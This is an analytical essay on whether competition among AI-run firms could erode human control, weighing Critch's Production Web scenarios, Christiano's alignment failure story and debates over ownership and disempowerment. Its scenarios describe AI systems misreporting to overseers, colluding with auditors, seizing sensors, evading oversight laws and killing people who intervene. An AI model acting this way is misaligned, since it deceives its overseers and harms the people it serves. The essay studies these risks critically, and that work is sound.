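# Many competing AI-run firms and the loss of human control

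## The claim and the forecast it answers

An AI-run firm is a business in which AI systems make most of the operating and management decisions, whoever owns it. Economists and AI safety researchers have begun to ask what would happen to people in an economy where many such firms compete. Their main worry is disempowerment, meaning people losing the ability to steer the economy and its institutions. This could happen even while incomes rise, and without a coup by an AI system, a company or a government.

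The worry is a reply to the more reassuring view that AI will spread through the whole economy, much as the transistor did, and that nobody will be able to use it to rule everyone else because everyone will have it. That view depends on a forecast of where AI's economic gains will come from.

### The broad-automation forecast

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the economic case in 2025 in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, where both then worked. They disputed the view that AI will matter mostly because it will do scientific research, a view they attributed to the heads of the leading laboratories, particularly Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

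Erdil and Barnett start from growth accounting, which divides past growth among its causes. Output per hour worked in the US rose by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Research by private firms supplied roughly 0.2 points of that, and they credit public research with about as much again, so research accounts for about a fifth of the total. Around half came from capital deepening, meaning that each worker had more equipment to use, and much of the rest came from things like better management and learning on the job. The US also spends about twenty times as much on all labour as on the labour of researchers. They reason that AI will produce the most value in ordinary jobs, because most wages are paid there.

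The one-fifth figure describes the past, when researchers were scarce and expensive. It is not enough to predict the effect of a huge supply of cheap ones, and Erdil and Barnett accept that automating research alone would still add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Their case therefore depends heavily on their separate argument about AI research itself.

The rival forecast is the software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes them better researchers, and the loop runs for a long time on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil and Barnett object that research needs experiments, experiments need computing power, and better ideas can replace only some of that computing power. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output. Erdil and Barnett know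 of no good estimate for AI research, so they borrow a figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, and conclude that at this value the loop would stall before software became ten times more efficient.

As a rough calculation, if research follows the standard constant-elasticity production function with an elasticity of 0.7, and researchers and computing power start with equal weight, even an infinite number of AI researchers on the same chips would raise the pace of research only about fivefold (2 to the power 7/3). Going further would require making more chips, which involves power plants, factories and much of the wider economy. The 0.7 comes from manufacturing, and nobody knows whether it applies to AI research. Erdil and Barnett themselves say that the evidence is poor.

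They also expect AI to automate ordinary work first. Of the 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists, they judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone, and only one of those six is among the five most important. By the time AI can prepare tissue samples and run a study from start to finish, it will also be able to do many jobs outside the laboratory. They therefore predict that the transition will be "diffuse and salient", with visible automation across the economy, waves of job losses and a change in public mood well before growth explodes.

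Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has since brought the dates forward and kept the central claim. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host understood Erdil to expect full automation of remote work in about thirty years. By November 2026 Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, according to Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a recorded discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil gave a software-only singularity a 10–20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both agreed that the gap was not enormous. The forecast is probably less reassuring given that Erdil, who co-wrote it, sees this much chance of the alternative.

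### Why it seems to rule out a takeover

Erdil and Barnett's essay is about growth, but its argument extends easily to takeover. To take over, an actor needs a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. In the usual account, it gets one through a software-only singularity, in which a single laboratory's systems improve themselves in private and end up years ahead. If progress is limited by the supply of chips and factories, and if the money is in selling AI to every bank, hospital and haulage company, then the leader has rivals close behind and everybody can see what is happening. In a podcast for Epoch AI, the two researchers moved in this direction, away from stories about a "single AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and towards economic forces and decentralised agents.

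The resulting world would be multipolar, meaning that several actors would hold substantial power and none could dictate to the rest. The opposite is a unipolar world. Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* uses a looser definition, that "no single AI or agent takes over the world", which a world full of weak actors would also fit.

Older estimates also suggest that a single firm would struggle to overpower the rest of the world. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller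 than the world's militaries. He thought such a firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to rob everyone else and get away with it. These estimates are less reassuring now that the leading laboratories have budgets of many billions of dollars. Christiano also noted that they apply only if change is gradual, because a sudden jump in capabilities, or in the value of what the firm owns, could still give it a decisive advantage.

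A takeover also does not require control of most economic output. Another participant in that discussion said that a small, well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Kokotajlo used the example of Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred men and many local allies, and suggested that an AI system could win in a similar way by advising one side in a war between humans. Broad automation thus makes takeover by one actor considerably harder but does not rule it out.

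### The reply

Suppose all the same that the forecast is right and nobody takes over. The reply is that this tells us how many centres of power there will be and leaves open whether people direct any of them. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Competition rewards delegation, which means letting an AI system make a decision that a person used to make. Firms that delegate more take business from firms that delegate less. (Empirical.)
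2. Delegation reduces human oversight, people's practical ability to understand, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. (Empirical.)
3. No firm, investor or government can stop the process alone, because whoever holds back loses ground to the others. (For firms this nearly follows from the first premise; for governments it is empirical.)
4. Therefore power that is spread across many firms can slip out of human control although nobody seized it.

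Competition rewards delegating decisions to AI only if the AI's judgement is better or cheaper than a manager's, after counting the cost of mistakes, lawsuits and customers who leave because they wanted to deal with a person. The market also has to be competitive enough that slower firms shrink. A company with a strong patent or loyal customers might keep its human managers for decades and do fine.

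Delegating decisions doesn't by definition mean losing oversight of them either. An owner who hires a manager gives up many decisions but can still inspect the books, ask questions and fire the manager. An owner who delegates to AI might have even better oversight, since one AI system can check another and explain what it finds. The argument therefore needs something more specific to be true in practice, such as that decisions come too fast and in too great a number for anyone to review, or that people who stop making a certain kind of decision gradually lose the skill to judge one.

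A government has options for stopping the process that a firm lacks. It can require human managers by law, and data centres are large and hard to hide. But it can't impose the same law abroad, and if delegation is profitable, a country that forbids it gets poorer relative to its neighbours. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) uses similar reasoning to conclude that if competition by default selects against what people value, the only lasting remedy is a "singleton", a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level. A singleton need not be a world government, but it would still concentrate power, which the world was supposed to avoid under the broad-automation forecast. Treaties between states might be enough, with less concentration of power. Erdil and Barnett's prediction of a highly visible transition counts against the claim that competition would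 end human control, because voters who have watched AI take over jobs for years are likely to demand rules, and in many countries at about the same time.

The argument also concludes only that control *can* slip away. Even if its premises are true, they don't establish how likely that is, how fast it would happen, or whether it would be bad for people. The two guests in the November 2026 debate also disagreed about that last question, which remains even if the transition is gradual. Patel says they disagreed over how well people should expect to fare among AI systems that "swamp humans in population size and cognitive power", and over how much it means that current systems mostly seem nice.

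### Income, ownership and control

People could keep or lose income, legal ownership and practical control separately, and treating these as one thing quickly leads to mistakes in arguments about AI-run firms. Some people already have one without another. A retired person on a state pension has an income but may own nothing. A saver with an index fund owns small shares of a thousand companies but directs none of them, and a hired chief executive may own hardly any of the company they direct. At present, though, some other person has whatever control the saver lacks. That might no longer be true in an economy of AI-run firms.

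Marlow Cold Freight is an invented company that moves frozen food. Two thousand people own its shares and elect a board of seven. In the first year, the board lets an AI system plan routes and set prices, and profits go up. By the fourth year, the system also buys the lorries, negotiates with customers' AI systems and rewrites the supplier contracts every night. The managers retire, the board does not replace them, and dividends triple.

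Then the shareholders vote by a large majority to keep a depot open in the town where the company began. The AI system doesn't refuse, but it reports that 1,100 contracts are based on the depot closing, that rivals would take the affected customers within days, and that keeping it open would cut the share price by 40%. Nobody on the board can check these figures, and nobody left at the company could run the routes without the system, so the board drops the plan.

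Marlow's shareholders have more income than before and the same legal rights. If the 40% figure is right, a sceptic could fairly say that they also have the same control, because they could have kept their depot and preferred the money. But the shareholders cannot check that figure, so they do not know whether keeping the depot would be that expensive or the estimate is wrong, and next year they will know less. Much of the cost also comes from outside the firm. If every haulier kept its depots open, no rival would be waiting to take Marlow's customers, and keeping the depot might cost very little.

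People as a whole can also get richer while losing influence. Bostrom distinguished two ways one group can outcompete another. It can take the other's resources until none remain, or it can grow faster, so that the slower group survives, perhaps with as many members as before, but holds an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. To illustrate the second case, suppose people direct 90% of all wealth at the start and their part grows by 3% a year, while the 10% that AI systems direct grows by 10% a year. After fifty years, the human-directed part has more than quadrupled, but its share of the total has fallen to about a quarter. Bostrom doubted that a group in this position could hold off its competitors indefinitely.

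### Earlier versions of the idea

The same 2004 paper contains an early form of the argument about delegation. Bostrom imagined uploads, human minds running on computers, that hire out more and more of their thinking to specialist modules, from arithmetic to decisions about their personal lives. In his scenario, uploads that insist on doing their own thinking lose out to those that delegate. *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on multipolar scenarios. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 18*, a later part of Grace's guide, biological humans might live poorly off savings or state support, and machines without consciousness might eventually replace them, leaving an advanced civilisation with nobody there to benefit. Grace thought the poverty unlikely as long as people held some capital, kept most of it safe from theft and fraud, and did not multiply too fast.

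In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander applied the argument to companies instead of minds, in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*. In his scenario, a battery maker replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with machines, each time for sound commercial reasons. An algorithm-run fund then buys the company, and eventually its customers are other companies like it. Alexander expected people to remain owners, as "stockholders of last resort", since every chain of investment has to begin with a human being. He thought such businesses would be hard to regulate. For instance, a ride-hailing program that takes payment in Bitcoin could keep running after the police arrested its author. Alexander didn't believe in this future, and thought an intelligence explosion would happen in a laboratory first. An ascended economy seemed likely to him only if advanced AI arrived with fast growth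 and without a near-term intelligence explosion, which is close to what Erdil and Barnett now predict. Andrew Critch later developed the idea in his story of the Production Web, and 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* calls it by a name taken from a paper by Jan Kulveit and co-authors.

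## Written scenarios of an economy that stops needing people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described how AI could lead to human extinction without any one person, company or AI system being the cause. He told the main story, the Production Web, four times with different details. He wanted to explain the problem and left solutions for later.

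### The Production Web

In the story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing software companies use it to build "management assistants", which read a company's cash flows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can run their staff directly and settle quarrels. Companies in nearly every industry adopt it, and those without it fall behind.

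Automated companies negotiate faster than people can, and they begin to trade heavily with one another. Eventually a group of them, called the production web, needs nothing from companies outside the group. It includes companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. One member develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years most of the companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

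Human oversight then fails in several places. Banks are too slow for the companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they would have audited. Board members cannot tell whether their own companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Courts are little help because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are enjoying very cheap goods. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are working against people's long-term survival, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, until nobody can survive.

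In the second version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In the third, banks and regulators resist more. Some banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on how the companies' plans will benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then either loosen their own rules or become less significant.

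The fourth version is much faster. A company releases free bargaining software to promote its digital currency, and developers use it to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are software-only businesses that trade through self-executing contracts. After a month there are five DAOs. After five months they have deals with almost every major company, and in the second year three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

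All four versions keep the competitive pressure to produce, and in all four people lose control and then die. They differ in the order of events and in who carries out each step. The fourth also relies on things that the others do without: the DAOs run news sites that slant public opinion, homeowners receive free cars and yachts so that they won't support regulation, and armed drones visit heads of state who hesitate to give up their nuclear weapons. This is closer to a takeover by force than to gradual drift, so it does less to support the idea that competition alone would be enough.

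Writing out a scenario can show that a series of events is coherent, and it exposes assumptions that a summary would hide, but it doesn't establish how likely the events are. Detail makes a scenario easier to picture, but each added step it depends on makes it less likely. If seven steps each have an 80% chance given the ones before, all seven happen only about 21% of the time.

Critch's variants partly address this problem. If "management first" and "engineering first" lead to the same outcome, a forecaster doesn't need to predict which comes first. But the steps that every version shares still have to happen. Critch also wrote all four endings, so their agreement shows which parts he believes are robust but doesn't test whether they are.

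The scenarios share an assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. A reader who admired the post doubted this in a later review, partly because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

The versions all describe what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of the walkers, the rest carry on and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people in front choose the route, but different people may be in front at different times. Critch adds that talking the whole group out of going may be easier than stopping just one person.

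In the economy, competition keeps the group walking. Critch calls it a control loop because slower ways of producing lose business and disappear, no matter who uses them. Suppose the board of Marlow Cold Freight, the invented haulier whose shareholders failed to save their depot, switched off its AI system. Marlow's customers would move to its rivals, and AI systems would still manage nearly all deliveries of frozen food. Making the system perfectly loyal to Marlow's shareholders wouldn't change the other hauliers either. The market is harsher than the restaurant example, because a bankrupt haulier can't rejoin it the way a straggler can rejoin the group.

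*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, uses the example of the 2010 "flash crash", a small real case of harm with nobody in charge. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of US shares within minutes. People were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage, so the crash is an example of diffuse responsibility but not of a process that resists correction.

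Critch wants to change how firms interact, because fixing one firm would not stop the process. He would reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and give firms more cooperative ways to deal with each other, though he says more work is needed to establish what "tolerable" would mean in any given industry. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, thinks such a disaster would most likely come through particular kinds of market failure, which might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

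These remedies could easily conflict. Antitrust law is generally meant to increase competition, and it often forbids rivals to agree to slow down, which is what the boards in Critch's story would need to do. Critch mentioned antitrust law as one reason the boards might fail to reach a bargain.

He also thinks it's valuable, and arguably necessary, to give every AI system strong preferences against pushing people aside. The argument about robustness shows only that aligning one firm isn't enough, so aligning all of them might still work.

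### Would an aligned firm turn on its shareholders?

Paul Christiano made the main objection in the comments below Critch's post. He agreed that competition forces firms to produce and reinvest a great deal, but pointed out that competition doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. That depends on alignment, the degree to which an AI system's behaviour serves the people it is meant to serve, here the firm's shareholders. A well-aligned firm would also automate fully, join the same trade network and produce about as efficiently as the others. If food or clean air ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Christiano also asked why the firm's AI chief executive, if it could see where things were heading, wouldn't explain this to the board.

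Critch first answered that alignment comes in degrees, and that treating a number very close to 1 as if it were 1 is dangerous. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero. This matters if each decision builds on the last and nobody corrects the errors. If the decisions are separate, a firm that gets 0.01% of them wrong makes a hundred mistakes in a million decisions and probably does very well.

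He also described how the shortfall would grow. At first the AI chief executive checks regularly with the board. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even though the AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Each board wishes the others would stop doing this, but nobody manages to negotiate a halt.

Christiano replied that a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while moving away from what they really want is misaligned, and is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. The dispute is partly about what counts as misaligned, but more importantly about how much business a firm would lose by continuing to serve people.

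Christiano thought that spending some income on keeping people alive would reduce an owner's share of wealth very little. He estimated that if owners saved 99% of their income on average and one owner saved 95%, that owner's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth simply grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is nearer a third, which strengthens his case.) But the loss depends heavily on the gap in savings rates. On the same simple assumption, an owner who saved only 50% would be left with about 1% of their original share. Keeping people alive costs a roughly fixed amount, so it would take up half of an owner's income only while the economy was still small. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the early years, when Critch expected firms that ignored human values to have a real advantage.

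Christiano asked several times where this advantage would come from. Critch's most specific answer was that organisations with simple aims, such as growth, can cooperate more easily than organisations that care about complicated human values. Christiano objected that the firms in the story are rivals, so an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with a Chinese one would lose money and competitors would drive it out of business. Critch suggested that two monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained. Christiano's position seems stronger here, because firms that serve people could make the same profitable agreement.

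The firms in the original story look misaligned from the start. Their real objectives are opaque sets of parameters that training has tuned for productive business practices, and nobody in the story checks whether these match what shareholders want. In Critch and Russell's later version, the firms have instead learned to pursue a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status by imitating human business leaders. This makes it easier to see where the goals come from, since nobody has to want production for its own sake. Critch and Russell also effectively concede much of Christiano's argument, because a system that copies how managers behave may not serve the shareholders who employ them.

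A week after Critch's post, Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) described a similar scenario in which poor alignment is more to blame. AI systems run factories, investments and armies that people no longer understand, so people judge the systems by results. Early on, one AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors. People respond sensibly by adding cameras, auditing the auditors and penalising systems whose good results later turn out to be false.

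This works for years. But it trains the systems to ensure the reports never show trouble, and people gradually lose the ability to check for it. Eventually machines take over the sensors and data centres, feed them perfect news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Competition still matters in this version, because a country that paused alone would expect to become militarily irrelevant. The story was not Christiano's central forecast. He expected alignment to be somewhat easier than in the story, society to be less competent, and the outcome to be better.

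Rohin Shah, who summarised both scenarios for a newsletter on AI alignment, judged that each requires failures of both alignment and coordination, and that neither scenario would be very plausible if people largely fixed one of those problems. Critch agreed, which is a considerable concession because it means competition among well-aligned firms probably wouldn't produce the Production Web. He still argued that an extra researcher would do more good by working on cooperation, because companies already have strong reasons to work on alignment.

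### Countries competing for automated firms

Governments could also provide the missing coordination. Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, noted that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total of about $130 trillion. These governments already regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction. If their AI advisers were even reasonably honest, the governments would learn of the danger, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. Critch was less confident. He put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures competing to give up control of their technology until humanity dies out this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

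*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) retells the Production Web with much more about this competition between countries. In its version, a steelmaker's purchasing system gets quotes from automated suppliers in seconds and from human ones in hours, so within months it buys only from the automated ones. As automated firms come to control most manufacturing, several governments pass laws that require human oversight of major business decisions. The AI managers then announce plans to move abroad, or turn their firms into DAOs with no legal home. Other countries offer tax breaks because automated firms bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals for their workers. A country that keeps its oversight law loses the firms and their tax revenue, and its politicians get the blame.

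Treaties fail in this story too, because any country that cheated would take markets from the rest. Most people don't rebel, since goods and houses are cheap and several governments tax heavily and share out the revenue. These heavy taxes are hard to reconcile with the tax breaks. If countries undercut one another to attract firms, the money for redistribution should shrink just as people come to depend on it.

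The threat to leave is also weaker than it looks, because moving a firm's headquarters doesn't free it from rules on what it sells. A drug company must satisfy American regulators to sell in America, wherever its head office is. In the same work, Grey and Segerie cite pharmaceuticals as an industry where strict approval rules and liability keep fierce competition from reducing safety.

Their automated firms respond to this by no longer trading with strict countries. But refusing to trade is a strong threat only when the firms no longer need a country's customers and the country still needs the firms' goods. A large market like the US or the EU would therefore have the most influence early on, before automated firms could survive on trade with each other. Whether it would use that influence in time is a political question, and the scenario just assumes an answer.

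### From losing control to dying out

Critch and Russell explain in four steps why people might die in such an economy. First, AI spreads while it is helping its users. Second, people hand over control because fast firms win business and prefer to deal with other fast firms. Third, people fail to agree on when to slow down. Fourth, the closed web of firms has no incentive, as producer or consumer, to protect human well-being, and it eventually becomes harmful.

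The last step needs more support than the others, because having no incentive to protect people is not a reason to harm them. Critch and Russell compare the web to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and seawater and sometimes poisons fish and swimmers as a side effect. For a side effect to kill everyone, the web would have to keep growing until it took the land, water or air that people live on, without anyone stopping it in time. Competition might explain the growth, but not why armies, voters and owners would all fail to act when their own lives were at stake. Critch and Russell leave this partly open, and their possible endings include extinction, war, and a planned shutdown followed by decades of hardship.

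Critch later proposed an explanation that has less to do with markets. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) gave a 50% chance of extinction through "industrial dehumanization", the gradual automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people, in addition to a 35% chance that humanity would die after losing control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level abilities. He expects deaths from industrial dehumanization because he thinks 1–10% of people will tolerate the process and gain power from it, until they die too. Some would care only about their own goals, and others would see AI as humanity's rightful successor.

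These figures are personal judgements. Critch says that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, seem to accept human extinction. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, who are not a representative sample of humanity. But if he is right about their influence, obedient AI wouldn't prevent extinction, since it would obey these people too. One reader replied that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, so the harder problem would be getting them to agree that it was coming.

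*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a political route to such an economy. People befriend humanoid robots, campaigners compare the robots' treatment to slavery, and more and more jurisdictions give robots legal rights. From 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, and they come to outnumber people first as consumers and then as voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, so people starve, and machines kill those who revolt.

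Critch and Tsimerman classify this scenario as unintentional, although the killing of the rebels looks deliberate. They present it as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. The scenario depends heavily on governments giving the vote to machines that factories can produce in any number. Competition between firms puts little pressure on governments to do this, and a government that saw the problem could refuse.

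Critch's remedy became more concrete in the 2024 essay. He argues there for strengthening industries that serve people rather than machines, such as health care, farming and education, so that businesses with money and political influence have a stake in keeping people alive. He co-founded a health care company partly for this reason. When a reader asked how people could keep regulators on their side without economic, political or military power, Critch replied that they couldn't, and that people would have to keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction.

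## Does owning AI-run firms keep people in control?

Owning the AI-run firms is the obvious way for people to keep economic power over machines. The profits would go to people, and it might not matter much that hardly anyone has a job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four co-authors, is the best-known argument that ownership would not be enough.

### Why institutions serve people

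Kulveit and co-authors think that the economy, the state and culture currently serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work, thinking and cooperation, so they have to keep enough people healthy, trained and willing to turn up. The tendency of institutions to serve people because of this dependence is called implicit alignment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints their paper's core claims in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), including that implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen society without it.

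Implicit alignment works without anybody intending it. A trucking company that treats its drivers badly has trouble hiring. A minister who wants to rob the public needs clerks, and one of them may refuse or talk to a newspaper. Duvenaud said in a later discussion that the need for staff gives people some bargaining power, though it puts no firm limit on how badly bureaucracies and corporations can treat them.

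AI could weaken people's influence over firms and governments in several ways. A firm that replaces its staff with AI no longer has to please them. As wages shrink, most people spend less, so firms have less reason to make what those people want. A government that taxes AI profits instead of people's pay loses less when people are poor or angry. Firms can also use their growing wealth to shape public opinion and lobby for looser rules, which make them richer still. Kulveit and co-authors stress these links between business, politics and public opinion because the usual remedy for trouble in one area is pressure from another. For example, voters can rein in companies only while voters still have influence. Mowshowitz adds that people could lose the leverage that comes from physical force. Even past dictators had to keep people alive to work and fight, and had to worry about revolts.

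One of the paper's historical comparisons is with rentier states, whose governments live on revenue from oil or other natural resources. These governments need less from their citizens, and many give them little say. The comparison probably understates the change AI could bring in one way, because even an oil state needs human engineers and soldiers. But the rulers of oil states are people, and oil has often made them richer and harder to remove. Norway was also a democracy before it found oil, and has stayed one. Rentier states are therefore better evidence that most people could lose power to a few others than that everyone could lose it.

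### The case that owners stay in charge

Tom Davidson (2025), who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, made a similar objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that people will stop earning wages, but argues that if AI systems earn nothing either, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AI systems do earn wages, he expects those wages to fall until they barely cover the cost of running the systems, because firms can quickly make more computing power. The systems would then have nothing to save. If their wages stay high anyway, governments can tax away more than half.

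The step about low wages is the weakest. As one reader pointed out, the same reasoning would imply that companies can never grow, since competition pushes their revenue down towards their costs. But some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and build a lasting advantage. Davidson accepted that AI wages probably wouldn't fall quite all the way.

His point about competition is stronger. Like Christiano, he sees no reason competition would make owners give up the profits. An owner can let AI systems run a firm without supervision and still collect the dividends. So even if the firms that delegate the most to AI always win, people could still own the winners.

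Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument about control in comments on the paper. Shareholders, directors and ministers mostly want to keep their power. Before they change how an organisation works, they can ask AI advisers whether the change would make them lose control, and choose something else if it would. They don't need an agreement with their rivals, because each is only protecting their own position. Duvenaud called this an obvious objection that the paper hadn't directly addressed.

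Another commenter offered Greenblatt a test case. Two teams of people and AI systems compete for a week, and only the more powerful team survives. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible. Team B asks for the same, on condition that its people stay in charge. The commenter expected team A to survive, with its people no longer in power. Greenblatt replied that if the AI is aligned, B's system can compete in exactly the same way as A's and let people decide later how to use the winnings. The extra cost is keeping the people alive, and by Greenblatt's estimate feeding everyone on Earth costs around 1% of world output today. (Keeping everyone as comfortable as they are now would cost far more, as a third commenter pointed out, though the share would shrink as the economy grew.)

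If the AI isn't aligned yet, B needs time to fix it. Greenblatt supposed that B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and that it spends one month on safety work with a 50% chance of success. B then finishes first a third of the time and has aligned AI in half of those cases, so its chance of winning with people in charge falls from a half to a sixth. This assumes B loses the month only once. If every new generation of AI required another month, B would fall further behind each time. Greenblatt saw whether the delay repeats as a main point of disagreement, and nobody in the exchange had evidence to settle it.

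Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the broad-automation forecast, compared people in such an economy to today's retirees, who live comfortably on savings, investments and state support without working. He added that each individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet the law still protects individuals. Owners also have strong legal powers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on AI-run companies, notes that a human owner who disliked how the AI was using the company's money could take all the assets as dividends and wind the company up.

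Retirees are a reassuring example partly because the working people who protect them have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. An AI system has neither reason to honour a pension, so it would do so only if it were trained to or if someone could force it to. The ownership objection depends heavily on the assumption that AI systems would honour people's claims, and its defenders mostly accept this. Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher who commented on the paper, said that AI makers must be able to prevent serious lying by their systems if they want to, that AI systems mustn't get strong property rights before people can trust them, and that there mustn't be a catastrophic war. He put the chance of AI systems scheming against people at perhaps 20%. One of the paper's authors replied that the condition on rights would probably fail first, in practice if not in law, as competition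 pushed firms to let AI systems make the decisions.

Davidson still guessed that everyone losing power despite aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This was a rough guess after he had spent a couple of days with the paper. Even if he is right, most people could still lose power, because extreme concentration would leave it with only a few.

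### What happened to the landowners

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks owning today's capital won't be enough to keep people in control, and compares them to the European aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class held most of the capital in almost every society and controlled its politics. Within 100 to 200 years, the landowners had lost most of their relative power, peacefully in many countries, even though they had seemed well placed to own the new economy because factories and railways needed huge investments.

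Millidge attributes this to a change in the form of capital. The aristocrats owned land, but the growth was in factories, mines and canals. They could have sold their land and invested in industry, but much of the growth went to new firms that began with a small loan and expanded out of their own profits, which left outsiders little to buy. Landowners also couldn't charge an industrialist close to what a site was worth, because they knew about farming but didn't know how much a factory could earn. Millidge expects AI to create new forms of capital with the same problems.

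Even small losses add up. If the original owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, they are down to half after 69 rounds. If they lose half each time, they have less than 1% after seven rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners today probably capture less than half of new value. But his arithmetic holds only if nothing flows back. Suppose that in each round people lose 1% of their share to AI systems, while taxes and trade return 5% of the AI systems' share to people. People's share then settles at about 83%.

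The newcomers who displaced the aristocrats were also people. For people as a whole to lose out, AI systems would have to keep the gains for themselves, either legally or in practice. Millidge sees little direct commercial reason to build AI systems that work for nobody. He thinks they would more likely come from mistakes, hostile people, or firms adding a little more autonomy every year. Without such systems, the history of the aristocracy suggests only that new human owners will replace the old ones.

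*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests that if AI systems did accumulate capital of their own but respected people's property, two economies could exist side by side. The human economy would grow fairly slowly while the AI economy boomed, and all the gains from the faster growth would go to the AI economy. This resembles Bostrom's case of the group that survives but falls behind.

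Reinvested profits can shift ownership in this way without any AI owners. In the one-country simulation in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), foreign owners of automation who pay no tax on their extra profits and reinvest them locally end up with nearly 70% of the country's capital. Taxes on these profits and a public fund that buys shares both slow the shift. But in an extreme case, where the profits approach half of national output, the full set of policies only keeps foreign ownership below 60%. The exact percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but ownership would shift in the same way if AI systems collected the profits and could keep them.

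A small saver could try to share in the growth through an index fund. In the discussion of Davidson's essay, Kulveit doubted that such a fund could keep up with an economy in technological upheaval. A defender of the paper added that most people in the US and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, possibly as a side effect of laws meant to protect them. But Davidson had suggested that AI systems would invest actively on people's behalf, and another reader noted that the same laws restrict AI systems at least as much as people. The restrictions therefore mainly help human insiders, so they are a reason to expect inequality among people, but they don't explain why AI systems would get ahead.

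Even large investors in AI companies can lack the final say. Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), show that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from investors who want profits but let self-appointed individuals override them and decide how much profit to give up for humanity's benefit. These investors lost control to other people, under an arrangement they could have read about before investing. Millidge worries about a less visible loss of control, in which managers know so much more than shareholders that they can mostly ignore them. He expects this to get much worse when the managers are AI systems smarter and faster than any shareholder.

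A company can also raise its share price while harming its shareholders. Someone who owns part of a chemical plant and lives downwind of it gains as an investor but may lose more as a neighbour. The pollution is an externality, a harm from the firm's decision that falls on others, including some of its owners. An AI manager perfectly aligned with the share price would keep polluting. Selling the shares wouldn't stop the pollution, because the buyer would own the same plant. Greenblatt's argument that people will look after their own power works well when the threat comes from inside their own company, but when the harm comes from what all companies do, shareholders who see it clearly may still need a law to stop it.

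### Taxes, kings and the state

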